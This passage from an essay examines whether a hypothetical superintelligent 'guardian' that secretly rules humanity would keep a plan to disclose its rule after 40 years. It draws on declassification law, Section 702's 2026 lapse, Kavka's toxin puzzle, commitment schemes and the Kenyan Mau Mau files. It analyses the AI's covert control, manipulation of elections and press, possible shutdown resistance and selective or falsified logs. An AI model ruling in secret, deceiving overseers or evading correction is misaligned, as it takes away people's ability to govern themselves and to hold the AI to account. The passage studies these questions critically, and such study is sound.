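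Releases have also been late under laws written for particular secrets. In 1992 Congress required the release of all records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 26, 2017, unless the president certified that further delay was necessary. Trump postponed part of the release, Biden postponed it again, and a large final batch came out only in March 2025. The Nazi War Crimes Disclosure Act dates from 1998, but in 2026 the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee was still urging the president to order the release of remaining records, with the support of the Public Interest Declassification Board.

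### The Foreign Relations series

Since 1861 the State Department has published *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official collection of diplomatic documents. Historians edit it, and other historians rely on it heavily. Its 1989 volume on Iran, covering 1951 to 1954, left out the CIA's part in the central event of that period. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, in a coup.

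Readers noticed the omission at once. Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who ran the coup, had published a memoir about it ten years earlier, so historians knew what a complete volume should contain. Warren Cohen, who chaired the committee of scholars advising the State Department on the series, resigned in protest in 1990. A reader who had never heard of the coup could have taken the volume for a full account. The same danger exists with any archive selected by whoever kept the secret.

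Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires the series to be a thorough, accurate and reliable record of major foreign policy decisions. The law forbids editors to omit material to conceal a defect of policy, and it requires each volume to appear within 30 years of the events it covers. Agencies must give the department's historians access to their records and complete declassification reviews within 120 days, and a committee of outside scholars monitors the work. On paper, the law is much stronger than an executive order, because a president can't change a statute alone.

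Even so, the State Department has repeatedly missed the 30-year deadline. Its new volume on the 1953 coup in Iran came out in June 2017, 64 years later. The department had delayed it for part of that time because it feared disrupting nuclear negotiations with Iran. By 2017, the New York Times had already published a secret CIA history of the coup, and the CIA had acknowledged its role in documents released in 2013. The CIA had also destroyed many of its files on the operation decades earlier, so a disclosure deadline could not make them public.

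The volume on the Congo took a similar course. Earlier volumes had left the covert operations out of their coverage of the Congo crisis of the early 1960s, so the historians prepared another one to include them. It spent nearly 20 years in review and appeared in December 2013, 53 years after the first events in it. A Senate investigation had made part of the story public in 1975, when it described the CIA's plotting against the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, so reviewers can evidently go on protecting a fact officially long after it becomes public.

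Records of covert actions are particularly hard to publish because the government must first agree to acknowledge the actions. A panel with members from the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council staff makes that decision. These acknowledgements stopped in 2016. The 2017 Iran volume could still appear because the government had already acknowledged that operation, but volumes that depended on a new acknowledgement had to wait or be published with material missing. The law sets a 30-year deadline but gives the historians no way to make the panel decide.

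The series has made some progress since. A volume on the Iran hostage crisis came out in 2020. Another, on relations with the Soviet Union from January 1983 to March 1985, came out in 2021, six to eight years late. In fiscal year 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 39 full-time employees working on declassification for the series. The State Department still reports to Congress on its work, and the Office of the Historian's *Reports to Congress* lists a report on 2025 filed in February 2026.

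The deadline has probably helped anyway, because it gave the scholars on the committee something definite to complain about each year. Without their complaints, there might have been no second Iran volume. They could see that a volume was late because they knew it was supposed to exist. A deadline helps outsiders only if they know roughly what to look for, as Britain's hidden colonial files on Kenya also show.

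### Powers that lapse unless somebody renews them

Declassification would let people learn what the guardian had done, but it wouldn't remove the guardian. With a sunset rule, legislators write a statute that puts an expiry date on the power itself, and officials lose that power on the date unless a new law renews it.

A sunset clause shifts the burden from a power's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of a permanent American surveillance power need majorities in both houses of Congress to repeal it, and two-thirds of each if the president vetoes the repeal. If the power has a sunset, either house can end it by not voting to renew it, so supporters have to explain how they have used it and find the votes again.

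Research on temporary legislation gives reasons for and against sunset rules. Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that expiry dates suit legislators who must act before they know much. They can respond to an emergency, see how the measure works, and make the next decision with better information. Rebecca Kysar (2006) was much more critical of expiring tax provisions in *The Sun Also Rises*. Groups that benefit from a provision have to lobby for every renewal, which gives legislators repeated chances to collect campaign contributions. An expiry date also makes a tax break look cheaper in budget forecasts, even if everybody expects Congress to renew it.

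Temporary security powers have often been long-lived. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It kept renewing or re-enacting these powers until a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, replaced them. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

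Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records. From 2006 the government relied on a secret interpretation of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When Congress renewed the provision in 2010 and 2011, the public did not know about this, and many of the members who voted knew little about it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the programme. At the next expiry date, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the provision lapse.

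The same sort of sunset rule had very different effects before and after 2013. A legislature can renew a power every few years without examining it if the important facts are secret. Once the facts came out, the expiry date gave opponents leverage because the government needed their votes to renew the power. Disclosure and the sunset together worked fairly well, but only after seven years of bulk collection and an illegal leak.

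### What happened to Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a better-known surveillance power, reached its expiry date in 2026. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let agencies monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the procedures, and a special court approves them for up to a year. The government can then direct communications companies to help. Agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, and reformers want to require a warrant before agencies search the collection for information about an American. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, according to the government, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702.

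Congress had last renewed the power in April 2024, for two years. As that term neared its end, Congress had not agreed on what should come next, so it passed short extensions. *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says* (Kim, 2026) reported a first short extension on April 18. On April 30 Congress passed another, which moved the expiration date to June 12. The House vote was 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

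A third bill would have moved the date again, to July 2. According to the Congressional Record, its sponsor asked the House to suspend its rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported on June 11 that the bill did not pass. Members left for a recess, and the authority ended the following night. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) described this as the first lapse since 2008 and attributed the breakdown of talks to a Trump appointment that Democrats opposed.

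Section 702's sunset held, at least in law, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders and directives already in force continue until they expire. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants stronger privacy protections, pointed out that collection could lawfully continue until March 2027 because the court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026. That is about nine months after the statute's expiry date. A court had settled much the same question in 2008, when it held that a directive to a company remained in force after the temporary statute behind it expired.

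After March 2027, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to return to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Six days before the lapse, two Republican Senate committee chairmen urged the executive branch to identify the intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president could replace an expired statute with an order, the sunset would be a much weaker limit. The Congressional Research Service mentions no such order by June 22.

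The fight then became about which Congress would decide. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, and the new members take their seats in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by the Republican senator Mike Rounds to renew Section 702 before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act early. He expects the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

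Opponents also see an opportunity. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of November 20, Congress had still not renewed the power.

Much remained secret throughout. The court's order of March 2026 was classified. Two senators asked for its publication within 15 days, but as of June 22 the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that it had been published. The public was therefore debating a power without being able to read the latest order under it. But people knew that the power existed, who used it, roughly what it allowed and when it would end. That was enough for privacy groups to organise, for voters to choose different representatives, and for the House to withhold its approval.

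### An AI with an end date

Sunset rules for AI rulers exist only as proposals. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is the most relevant because its design includes a time limit. The nanny would watch people, delay far more powerful AI, prevent other dangerous technologies, control many robots, and help abolish disease and scarcity.

Goertzel would build several restraints into the AI nanny's goals. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its task, and it would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

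However, the nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than return it to people, so humans would still have a ruler after the promised date. The handover is also hard to reconcile with the nanny's other work, because an AI that suppresses threatening technology has to suppress most candidates for its own successor and then at some point recognise one as safe. Human legislators face a milder version of this problem when they ask an intelligence agency whether the threat that justified its powers has passed.

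Another restraint, which comes close to Kant's test, would strongly inhibit the nanny from doing anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. A guardian with this inhibition would have had trouble leaking a candidate's letters before an election. But the nanny would have to predict what people would think, and under covert rule nobody could tell it that the prediction was wrong. Since people would build the nanny openly, they could at least object when it misjudged them. They would also know about the 200 years and could track how many had passed.

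A statute expires even if the agency that uses it wants to continue, because companies, judges and clerks outside the agency stop recognising the authority. The nanny's deadline is a goal inside the machine, so it works only if the builders got the goals right and they don't change. If the nanny decided in year 199 to remain, people would notice immediately, but it isn't clear that they could do anything about it.

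### The guardian's clock

No statute or builder set a date for the guardian, and it has told no one about year 40. The surveillance power under Section 702 ends if Congress does nothing, but if the guardian does nothing in year 40, its rule and the secrecy both continue.

The American deadlines slipped often, and the people who pushed them back were usually the ones with secrets to protect. A guardian may or may not have the same incentive to postpone, but nobody could check whether it had kept to its deadline. A historian in 1995 could work out that a volume on the events of 1960 was overdue. The guardian's subjects in year 45 would not know of any deadline, because both its rule and the plan to reveal it would be deep secrets.

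The table compares the arrangements. An entry is empty if nobody except the holder of the secret or power performs the task.

| Arrangement | Who sets the clock | Who can extend it | Who notices a missed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic declassification | The president, by executive order | Agencies, subject to the appeals panel; the president | Requesters, historians, the Public Interest Declassification Board, Congress |
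| *Foreign Relations* series | Congress, by statute | Congress; in practice also agencies that review slowly | The committee of scholars, historians, Congress |
| Section 702 | Congress, by statute | Congress; court-approved certifications can run on for up to a year | Members of Congress, companies, the court, the press |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Its builders | *Empty*: only the nanny, if its goals change | Anyone who knows the published date |
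| Hidden guardian | *Empty*: only the guardian | *Empty*: only the guardian | *Empty*: nobody else knows there is a date |

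## Whether a hidden guardian would keep its plan to disclose

Nobody else can make the guardian disclose in year 40, so it will do so only if it still wants to. The plan is most useful to the guardian in year 1, when it is part of the excuse for ruling in secret. A ruler that means to answer for its conduct seems better than one that doesn't. By year 40 the guardian no longer needs that excuse, so the benefits of disclosure itself have to outweigh the disadvantages.

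Disclosure could do serious harm, and the longer the guardian waits, the more there would be to reveal. People would learn that the guardian had steered elections they remember, and governments that owe their authority to those elections might fall. Some families would learn that it had let their relatives die to stay hidden.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that openness is worth 6 units a year to the public from the day of disclosure, and that the guardian values each year at 0.95 times the year before. The total value is 6 + 5.7 + 5.415 + … = 6/(1 − 0.95) = 120. Suppose also that the disruption from disclosure does 100 units of harm at the start of the guardian's rule, and 2 more for each year of concealment. The net value of disclosing in year *t* is then 120 − (100 + 2*t*) = 20 − 2*t*. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

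| Year of disclosure | Worth of openness | Cost of disruption | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 15 | 120 | 130 | −10 |
| 40 | 120 | 180 | −60 |

On these figures the guardian should disclose immediately, so it needs another reason to wait. Suppose it must stay hidden until year 15 to prevent the war. By then disclosure is worth −10, and its value falls by 2 every year. A guardian that decides each year whether to disclose will always prefer to stay hidden.

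The plan looks much better from year 0. A loss of 60 that is 40 years away counts as only about 8, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times is roughly 0.13. If having a plan to disclose is worth 30 in year 0, because it makes covert rule easier to justify, then adopting the plan and carrying it out are together worth about 22. By year 40, however, the guardian has already had the 30 and can't lose it by staying silent, so disclosing is worth −60 and staying silent is worth 0. Discounting makes the loss look smaller at the start, but the guardian goes back on the plan because the benefit comes before the loss.

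### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case with the same structure. A billionaire offers somebody a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check what she intends. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

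By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking can't affect that, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Since she knows this at midnight, she can't really intend to drink. Planning to form the intention now and drop it in the morning doesn't help, because somebody with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

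If he is right, the guardian may have a problem in year 0 as well as in year 40, because it can do the calculation in advance. If it expects disclosure to be worth −60, it cannot sincerely intend to disclose, however useful the intention would be. A human ruler might sincerely intend to disclose because of an honest mistake about the future. The guardian's superior foresight, which strengthened Sidgwick's case for secrecy, makes an honest plan to disclose harder to form.

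Unlike the person with the vial, the guardian has some reason to carry out its plan, because openness is worth something. The puzzle therefore arises only if the guardian expects disclosure to do more harm than good. The guardian could also sincerely adopt a weaker intention, to disclose in year 40 if that turns out to be best for people. But this intention commits it only to what it would have done anyway, which on the invented numbers is to stay hidden.

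Some philosophers think the person with the vial can win the money. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines a reply by David Gauthier, who compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of pain, which is better than no money and no pain. Gauthier therefore holds that drinking is rational when the afternoon comes, and that she can intend to do it. A guardian that reasoned this way would disclose in year 40, because having the plan and keeping it was worth 22 at the start.

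Levy rejects the reply, arguing that even if it may be rational to form the intention, the act isn't rational, because once the money has been paid, drinking the toxin brings only pain. People can sometimes benefit from making themselves act irrationally later, but the later act is still irrational. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) is not persuaded by Gauthier's reply either. Even if Gauthier is right about what is rational, the guardian's subjects would need to know that it reasons as he does, and they have no way of finding out.

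### Time inconsistency

Ordinary governments face a similar problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that does what is best at each moment can end up with a worse result than if it had followed a rule, even when everybody shares its objective and it knows exactly what its policies will do. The best plan is then *time inconsistent*, meaning that the government will have reason to abandon it later, even though its goals haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

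One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government wants people to believe it won't protect any houses there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees, so they build the houses and the government ends up protecting them. Patents have the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would do best if the government let everyone copy it, but a government known to do this would get fewer inventions.

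Kydland and Prescott explain the mathematics with a two-period example. People act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. In the second period, the government treats those actions as settled and chooses the best policy from there. The government therefore ignores one term, the effect of second-period policy on first-period behaviour multiplied by how much that behaviour matters to the government's objective. The omission is harmless only if that term is zero.

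Good intentions don't remove the problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints are no surprise when a despot is greedy or citizens have conflicting goals. But Kydland and Prescott found trouble even in a society of identical households.

The missing term is zero for the hidden guardian. Nobody expects a disclosure in year 40, so nobody behaves differently in year 5 because of it. Strictly speaking, Kydland and Prescott's result therefore does not apply, but this is bad for the public. An ordinary government that breaks its promise to honor patents can expect inventors to stop investing, which gives it a reason to commit itself in advance. The guardian has the same temptation to abandon its plan, but it would lose nobody's cooperation by doing so and therefore lacks that reason to commit itself.

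An announcement in year 0 would have changed this. People who believed the disclosure date might have kept diaries and old letters to check the records against later. People who doubted it might have refused to cooperate with anything that looked like the guardian's work. The guardian would then have had something to gain in year 5 from being the kind of ruler that discloses in year 40.

### Waiting until people are ready

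The guardian might answthat disclosure would become less disruptive over time. People could get used to powerful AI, or get better at absorbing bad news about their own history. Suppose this growing readiness reduces the harm from disruption by 4 a year, while concealment still adds 2. The net value of disclosing in year *t* is then 20 + 2*t*, which is 100 in year 40, and the guardian would gladly disclose.

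But this doesn't justify waiting so long. Each year of delay also loses a year of openness, and the guardian discounts later benefits. Seen from year 0, disclosing immediately is worth 20, disclosing in year 9 or 10 is worth about 24, and disclosing in year 40 is worth about 13. If readiness grows faster, the best date moves later, but with these values for openness and discounting it is never after year 19, as long as the harm from disclosure falls by the same amount each year. To defend year 40, the guardian would have to argue that readiness comes late and suddenly, or that it had a separate reason for staying hidden.

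Waiting also probably wouldn't make people readier for a disclosure they don't know is coming. Forty more years of apparently free elections might make them trust those elections more and take the disclosure worse. The guardian could prepare them through the films and news it influences, but this would extend its covert rule, and the guardian alone would decide when they were ready. It might pick the moment when approval would be highest.

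### How the guardian could tie its own hands

In Kavka's story, the person's son suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could sign a contract to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. The billionaire's rules forbid such tricks, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. No such rules apply to the guardian, so it could arrange in year 0 for disclosure to happen whether or not it still wants to disclose in year 40.

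The oldest way for the guardian to bind itself to disclosure is to use trustees. It could deposit its records with nine law firms in different countries and instruct them to publish in year 40, whatever it tells them later. It could also encrypt the records and split the key by a known cryptographic method, so that any five firms could open them together but any four would learn nothing. This would keep a single dishonest firm from leaking the records and keep them readable if one firm went bankrupt.

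The difficulty is what to tell the firms. If they don't know what they are holding, they have little reason to resist a court order or a generous offer for the business, and a guardian that can swing elections can probably arrange either. If they do know, they may reveal the secret in the first week. If they instead keep quiet for 40 years, they become the guardian's accomplices, and the public will reasonably ask them to account for themselves too.

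A *time-lock puzzle* delays disclosure with arithmetic instead of trustees. The maker locks a message behind a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published the design in 1996, and *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) explains it. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, then chooses how many steps the solver must take. The solver starts with 2, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, then does the same with each new remainder. The remainder after the last step unlocks the message.

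With the tiny primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. A solver taking ten steps gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, ending at 16. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. She multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, then divides 2 to the tenth power (1,024) by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is 2 to the fourth power, or 16. In a real puzzle the primes are hundreds of digits long, and an outsider must work them out before using the shortcut.

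Rivest made a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in April 1999, and meant it to last about 35 years. *LCS35 Time Capsule Event*, a notice from the laboratory's successor, MIT CSAIL, describes a public promise to open a capsule of computing artifacts when somebody solved the puzzle. Solving it took roughly 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished on April 15, 2019, about 15 years early. Rivest reports that Fabrot's software took three years and three months. A team using specialised hardware finished on May 10, after two months of computation. Rivest then issued a new puzzle, meant to last until at least 2034.

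With an error of 15 years, the guardian's puzzle might open in year 12, and people would learn about the guardian before it had finished preventing the war. A time lock can also stay shut too long, because it opens only when someone has done the computation. If nobody had tried to solve LCS35, it would still be locked. Fabrot knew about LCS35 because MIT had announced it, but the guardian would have to post its puzzle anonymously and hope that somebody spent years of computing on a puzzle of unknown origin. The guardian also steers research, so it could delay a solution by slowing the development of the chips needed to open the lock, or by finding a more interesting job for anyone working on it.

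A guardian that bound itself to disclose could not cancel disclosure in response to bad news, such as signs that disclosure in year 40 might start another war. An honest guardian might refuse to bind itself for this reason, and outsiders could not tell it from a dishonest one.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

Trustees and time locks address whether the files come out, but not whether they are the same files the guardian kept at the time. The guardian could show that they are by using a *cryptographic commitment*. This usually involves a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find a second file with the same one. Each year, the guardian could add random characters to its log, to stop outsiders from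 testing guesses about the contents, and publish the fingerprint anonymously in a newspaper. In year 40 it would release the logs, and anyone could calculate their fingerprints and compare them with those in the old newspapers.

If the fingerprint for year 12 matches, the guardian wrote that log by year 12 and has not altered it since. This would be valuable evidence, because a guardian that had secretly backed a disastrous candidate could not change the log after the disaster to show that it had opposed him.

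A match doesn't show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the guardian wrote them. Suppose the guardian made 1,000 interventions in year 12 but recorded only 990, leaving out ten that involved forged letters. The shorter log would still match its fingerprint. The guardian could even prepare one frank log and one flattering log, publish a fingerprint string for each, and release only the log that suits it in year 40, since nobody would know what the other string was for.

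The guardian can make some cheating with its records harder by putting a fingerprint of each year's log into the next year's log. If it then withheld the log for year 12, the chain would have an obvious gap. But an intervention that was never logged leaves no gap, and the guardian could still keep a second chain of logs. To check whether the records are complete, people need evidence from outside them. They could take a list of close elections and ask why some aren't in the logs, or find an editor who is still alive and ask who brought him a particular story.

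A commitment also doesn't force the guardian to release anything. Readers can't recover the file from a fingerprint printed in a newspaper, so the guardian would still need a trustee or a time lock to ensure the file's release.

### A promise nobody has heard

The guardian might rely on its character instead of these mechanisms. If it treats promises as binding, it has a reason to disclose even at a loss of 60, and it can sincerely intend to do so. Kavka allows for something like this when he writes that promising oneself to drink the toxin could help one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Perhaps somebody could build an AI with this trait, but it isn't clear that the guardian has promised anything to anyone.

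If the guardian promised only itself that it would disclose its rule, it would face an objection from Thomas Hobbes. He argued that someone bound only to himself can release himself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Promises*, 2008). Levy adds that it borders on nonsense to say that people are morally obliged to keep promises to their past selves, especially when the past self already has what it wanted. The guardian of year 0 already has the excuse for covert rule that it wanted.

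A promise to the public may not bind the guardian, because the public never heard it. On many theories a promise needs some *uptake*, meaning that the recipient must know of it, accept it or rely on it. T. M. Scanlon, for example, argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations that the promisor deliberately created, and the guardian created none. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on somebody, and nobody turned down a job or put off a lawsuit because they expected disclosure in year 40. Stephen Darwall thinks that people must be free to refuse a promise, and some of the guardian's subjects would surely have refused this one and demanded to be told at once.

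The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes views more favourable to the guardian. Hallie Liberto argues that uptake can work retroactively, so that a promise can bind before the person it concerns has learned of it. The public might then take up the guardian's promise when it hears of it in year 40, but it will hear of it only if the guardian discloses. If the obligation depends on actual uptake, it binds the guardian only if the guardian keeps its word anyway. Albrecht holds that a parent who promises a small child an education can accept the promise on the child's behalf. This works only because the parent is already responsible for the child, and the guardian's critics dispute whether it has any such standing towards the public.

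Other philosophers put less weight on the listener. Seana Shiffrin objects to the common requirement that the person receiving a promise must believe it will be kept. Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* starts from the promisor's state of mind. It holds that a promise expresses a resolution, and that resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, all else being equal. An unheard promise might therefore still count as a resolution. But a guardian facing a disruption cost of 180 will probably not think that all else is equal, and a resolution alone doesn't entitle the public to demand anything.

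The guardian's best argument that it would keep its promise to disclose is that it owes the promise to the public, and only the public can release it. It could not ask for that release without revealing its rule, so it would have to keep the promise. On the invented numbers, though, keeping the promise would do people more harm than good. A guardian that kept it anyway would have to believe that people are owed the truth about who governs them even when the truth makes them worse off. That belief would make it very hard to justify hiding its rule for the first 40 years.

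## What the public can do once it has been told

Suppose the guardian follows its plan and opens its records in year 40. It has said it will answer for its rule, and people now have to decide what that involves. They could question it, punish it, make it compensate the people it harmed, or adopt what it did as their own.

### Explanation, judgment and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of how European institutions answer for their conduct, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing records isn't enough, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. The actor must also feel obliged to come forward,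 and can't be free to give whatever account it likes.

After a long delay, a guardian can fulfil its duty to explain better than a government can. Officials retire, forget and die, and outsiders often can't tell which of them was responsible for a decision, a difficulty Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. The guardian made all its decisions itself and can presumably remember year 3 as well as last week. But a good questioner needs to know enough to recognize a false answer. By year 40 the editor who received a story and the campaign manager who handled the leaked letters may both be dead, so nobody could contradict the guardian's account of what it told them.

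People can also pass judgment after 40 years, but they need standards to judge by. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed rules that already exist. Some of the guardian's acts, such as stealing a candidate's letters, would be ordinary crimes. It is much less clear what rule it broke by getting a true story to an editor at a well-chosen time. In political accountability, ministers answer to the representatives who delegated power to them, and representatives answer to voters for the same reason. Voters delegated nothing to the guardian, so they can't judge it by whether it did the job they gave it.

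Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to preserve. Bovens sides with scholars who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition, since without it the actor is only providing information. He counts fines, resignations, vetoes and even the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras as consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, lost her public image and her career through bad publicity. Such publicity can hurt politicians because they need other people's good opinion to hold office. The guardian ruled for 40 years without anyone's good opinion, so embarrassment might have little effect on it.

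If the guardian could have carried on ruling after 80% voted no, the referendum only measured public opinion. The guardian might promise to accept the result, even if people decided to switch it off. Bovens allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit. But a company that volunteers for an audit can't stop its investors from leaving when the audit goes badly, whereas the guardian could withdraw its promise after seeing the count.

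The superintelligence would do better to give up its means of resisting before the questions start, for example by handing over the computers it runs on to people who can turn them off. People would still struggle to confirm that it had no copy elsewhere, because they had failed to notice the original for 40 years.

### The Kenyan files at Hanslope Park

Britain's handling of its colonial files on Kenya shows what people can obtain from a government that discloses very late. In October 1952 the colonial government declared an emergency in response to the Mau Mau rebellion. It detained many people without trial, and its staff tortured some of them.

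As Kenya approached independence in 1963, officials there had to decide which files to leave behind. *Mutua & Ors v FCO* (McCombe, 2012), a High Court judgment, describes a general policy of keeping back documents that might embarrass the British government, the police, the armed forces or informers. The officials destroyed some files, including interrogation reports and papers headed "Forced Labour", and sent another 294 boxes to Britain.

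*A 'legacy of suspicion'* (Banton, 2023) describes about 20,000 records from British colonies that the government hid for decades while denying that they existed. Some of the concealment was closer to neglect. History Workshop reports that the files once sat in a stack labelled "Hayes Classified Archive", and that some Foreign Office staff assumed they were holding them for another agency. In 1994 the files moved to Hanslope Park, a government site near Milton Keynes. BBC News' *Mau Mau torture files were 'guilty secret'* reports that an internal review later called them a "sort of guilty secret" and found that some officials had chosen to ignore them.

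The files emerged because five elderly Kenyans sued the Foreign Office in 2009 over their treatment during the emergency. David Anderson, a historian advising them, thought about 300 boxes from Kenya were missing, and an official named Edward Inglett eventually traced them. In May 2011 the Foreign Secretary, William Hague (2011), told Parliament that he intended to release every part of every paper of interest, subject only to legal exemptions.

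The public gained access to the collection in 2012 and 2013. According to the government's guidance page, *Colonial administration files* (2014), a very small percentage is withheld, while Banton writes that many documents are redacted or closed for long periods. In 2022 the National Archives suddenly withdrew the whole series because of a worry about poisonous insecticide in the bindings. It took months to give this reason, and in the meantime researchers suspected a political motive.

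A guardian should expect more suspicion than this. If its log had a gap for year 12, people would assume the worst, even if a failed disk had caused it.

### What the survivors received

By 2012 the government no longer disputed that three of the claimants had been tortured. Paulo Nzili had been castrated, Jane Muthoni Mara had been sexually assaulted, and Wambugu wa Nyingi had been attacked and left for dead among the bodies at Hola camp, where 11 men died in 1959. The government argued that a fair trial was no longer possible because everyone who could have explained its policy at the highest level was dead, including three colonial secretaries, three military commanders and the governor.

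McCombe let the three claims go to trial, largely because so many documents survived. Nyingi was 84, Nzili was 85 and Mara was about 73. A fourth claimant, Susan Ngondi, had died at 71. The government had not admitted that anyone mistreated her, and she had left no signed statement or medical report, so McCombe refused her claim. The fifth claimant had already dropped his claim.

On June 6, 2013, Hague announced in *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims* an agreement covering 5,228 claimants, which cost £19.9 million including legal costs. According to BBC News' *Mau Mau torture victims to receive compensation*, that came to about £3,000 per victim, and only living survivors qualified. The survivors also got an admission, an expression of sincere regret and a promise to support a memorial in Nairobi, but the government continued to deny liability, and no court had ruled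 on who was responsible.

Another 40,000 or so Kenyans brought claims and got nothing. Their trial began in May 2016, and a judge ended all the claims in November 2018 (Garnham, 2023, *Dancan Murithi & Ors. v AVH Legal LLP*). 39 Essex Chambers (2018), whose barristers represented the government, quotes the judge's conclusion that the delay had made a fair trial of any of the core allegations in the first test case impossible. The government could not show exactly how the delay had harmed its defence because it didn't know what evidence it had lost, and the judge accepted that this was nobody's fault (12 KBW, 2019, *Kimathi and Others v Foreign & Commonwealth Office*).

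In English law, the time limit on a claim doesn't start to run while the defendant is deliberately concealing a relevant fact. The judge held that the test claimants could not rely on this rule, but the guardian's victims would have a strong argument for a similar one. Such a rule would preserve their right to sue, but their witnesses might die before the concealment ended.

The hidden files were not the main cause of the delay in Kenya. The survivors already knew what had happened to them, and McCombe found that the late disclosure of the files had not prevented the first group from suing. Kenya itself had banned Mau Mau organisations for four decades. Two books published in 2005, based on papers already in public archives, did most to prompt the claims.

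The scientist who lost her grant in year 8 knows much less. Probably only the guardian can estimate what she would have discovered with the money. Anyone who tried to compensate her would have to take the wrongdoer's word for the size of her loss, or pay everyone in her position the same amount.

### Ratification

The public could also ratify the guardian's acts. *Ratification* is a formal act by which a principal, or a public, adopts what somebody did in its name without authority. Suppose a clerk who has no authority to buy vehicles orders a van for his firm. The directors find out and decide to keep the van. The law then treats the purchase as if the clerk had been authorised from the start, and the firm has to pay. The guardian wants the referendum to authorise its rule in the same way, back to year 1.

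The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, sets out the conditions for valid ratification. Lawyers developed these conditions mainly for commerce, so they can't settle whether a people may ratify a government. But they reflect long experience with people who acted without permission and sought approval afterward, and the guardian has trouble meeting most of them.

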